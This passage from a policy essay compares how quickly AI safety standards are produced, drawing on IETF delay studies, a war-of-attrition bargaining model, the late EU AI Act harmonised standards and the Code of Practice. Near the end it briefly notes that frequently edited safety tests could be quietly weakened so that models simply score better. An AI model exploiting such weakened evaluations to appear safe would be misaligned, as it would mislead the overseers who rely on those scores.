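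Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of one group's domains are commercial, compared with 90% of another's. Standards take 600 days in the first group and 850 in the second, while other documents take 550 and 560. The second group is 250 days slower with standards but only 10 days slower with other documents. The remaining 240 days, or 8 days for each percentage point of difference in the commercial share, probably come from arguments over the standards themselves.

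With the real data, Simcoe estimated a delay of 7.8 days per percentage point of commercial share. That share grew by about 30 points over the period, which amounts to nearly eight months for a typical standard. Other estimates ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, or roughly four months to a year in total. The lowest uses standards alone. The main estimate measures the gap between standards and comparison documents, and part of that gap arises because the comparison documents got slightly quicker in more commercial groups.

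Commercial conflict doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Standards took 49 days longer each year, but the uncontroversial documents also took 31 days longer, so well over half of the increase was common to both. The IETF was also growing quickly, and its procedures may have become congested.

### Why delay grows with the stakes

Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* treats this kind of bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. Suppose two companies each want their own design to become the standard. Winning is worth $12 million more to each than losing, and each month without a standard costs each $1 million.

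A company that holds out for another month pays $1 million for a chance of gaining $12 million. This is worthwhile if the rival has more than a 1 in 12 chance of giving up that month. In equilibrium, each company gives up at a rate of about 1 in 12 a month, which leaves the other with no reason to change its plans. The dispute therefore ends at a rate of about 1 in 6 a month and lasts six months on average. If winning is worth $24 million more than losing and waiting costs the same, the dispute lasts a year on average.

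In Simcoe's own model, some delay is worthwhile because the design improves while people argue, and one side can win another's agreement with concessions such as cheap patent licences. The committee waits too long only when winning brings a private advantage and concessions are an inefficient way to compensate the losers.

This might explain why standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer, again relative to the comparison documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors usually care about only one or two standards, so they have little to trade. The evidence here is weaker, because the gap shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that SAFA can admit outsiders and still move quickly.

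The delays were worst for applications and for the protocols just beneath them, where companies were inventing new products. Researchers had settled much of the internet's core design before there was much money in it. AI developers, by contrast, were already selling their models when they began discussing joint safety standards.

A further problem with safety standards is that a developer that would rather have none loses nothing by waiting, and may gain, so it never has to give in. Microsoft and AOL, by contrast, both lost something while instant messaging had no standard, so each had a reason to settle eventually.

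### Forty-one months for one European standard

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations that run JTC 21, to write the AI Act's standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act*, and then missed a second one in August 2025. The second deadline looked unrealistic even when the Commission formally set it that June, as Euronews (2025) had reported in April that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

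The newsletter adamleonsmith lists several reasons for the delay. The standards were complex, the organisations were short of resources, the Act required things that no existing international work covered, and JTC 21, one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation, had to reach consensus. Only the last reason concerns consensus, and it's hard to say how much of the delay it caused because nobody has studied JTC 21 the way Simcoe studied the IETF.

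In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to speed up delayed standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would still see each draft before public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and publish, leaving any comments for the next version. A flaw found during the enquiry might therefore remain in the published standard, whereas an IETF group has to answer an objection before it can claim rough consensus.

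The EU also had to delay the law's high-risk rules. The European Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of standards, which would have given anyone who disliked the rules a reason to hold up the standards. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates. Stand-alone systems, originally due to comply from 2 August 2026, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into other products has until 2 August 2028 (*Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS). The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

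Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. That seems about right for the standards, since a later date does not speed up the committee.

On 19 October the Commission announced that the EU's official journal had cited the first standard, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The others were still in development. After CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission has to check it against the Act before citing it (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

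| Document | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IETF standard, 1993–2003 | First draft | Last draft | About 25 months |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Publication, July 2024 | About 39 months |
| First EU standard supporting it | Request, May 2023 | Citation, October 2026 | About 41 months |
| Law postponing the high-risk rules | Proposal, November 2025 | Adoption, July 2026 | About 8 months |

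The IETF figure understates the total time because it leaves out any discussion before the first draft and the editing after the last one. Even so, the comparison weakens the claim that standards bodies are faster. They seem fast compared with OSHA, which can take ten years or more to issue a workplace safety rule. But the EU's lawmakers wrote the whole AI Act in slightly less time than it took to produce one supporting standard, and they needed only eight months to change the Act's dates.

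As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. If it requested them in January 2027 and the first one took another 41 months, that standard would arrive in June 2030.

AI models can change a great deal in less time than it takes to agree on a standard. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Those eight months are about a third of the time an average IETF standard took in the period Simcoe studied. The difference in speed matters most for standards that specify a test. A rule about who has to report an accident can still apply after a new model comes out, which is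 one reason why Roberts and Ziosi would leave frontier testing to quicker organisations.

### What the faster methods give up

One alternative is to keep revising a standard without ever declaring it finished. WHATWG's editors can change the HTML standard on any day, and Hassabis wanted tests for frontier models to change perhaps every quarter. A test that model developers have learned to pass could then disappear within months. But auditors and courts need to know which text applied on the day a company released its model. The European Commission deals with this by citing a dated edition in the EU's official journal, so a company that wants the legal benefit has to follow the 2026 text until the Commission cites a newer one.

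Constant editing also favours people who can follow every change. A charity might manage to comment on one draft a year, but it could easily miss a small edit that makes a test easier. Browser makers can tolerate this because a bad edit to HTML soon breaks somebody's web page. The only visible effect of a bad edit to a safety test might be better scores, which would make the problem harder to notice.

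The EU used a different shortcut for its Code of Practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, which began in September 2024. Nearly a thousand participants could comment on three drafts, and the chairs decided what to change. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline but only a year after the Act was published.

Participants didn't vote on the code, so nobody could block it by holding out. Farrell and Simcoe's theory gives some support to this arrangement. They find that a neutral party who breaks deadlocks can improve on a war of attrition even without knowing which proposal is better, and the chairs presumably had some idea which was better.

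The drawback was that those who lost the arguments had not agreed to anything. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing also doesn't earn the presumption of conformity that comes with an officially cited standard. Some of the text also needed explaining. In October 2026 the EU published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a legal study of a single commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing serious risks. The study includes a detailed checklist for the part that most needed clarifying. Slowly written standards need guidance too, so the speed of drafting may not be the cause.

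JTC 21 may be losing some of the advantages of consensus without gaining much speed. On 27 November the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

A company's own safety framework is the quickest to change. The first version of Anthropic's, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In November 2026, The Next Web reported on a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

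The safety game makes the decision easy to understand, since a developer that pauses alone may only lose its lead to a rival. But outsiders who had relied on the promise, including people who joined Anthropic because of it, had no vote on whether to keep it. SB 53 at least requires large developers to publish and justify such changes.

The same freedom lets a company tighten its rules quickly. A standards committee might have spent a year debating Anthropic's 14-day wait. Legislators could let a developer strengthen its framework immediately but require, say, 90 days' notice before weakening it, so that outsiders had time to object. Such a rule would be hard to apply to changes like replacing one test with another, which a developer could call an improvement whether or not it was one.
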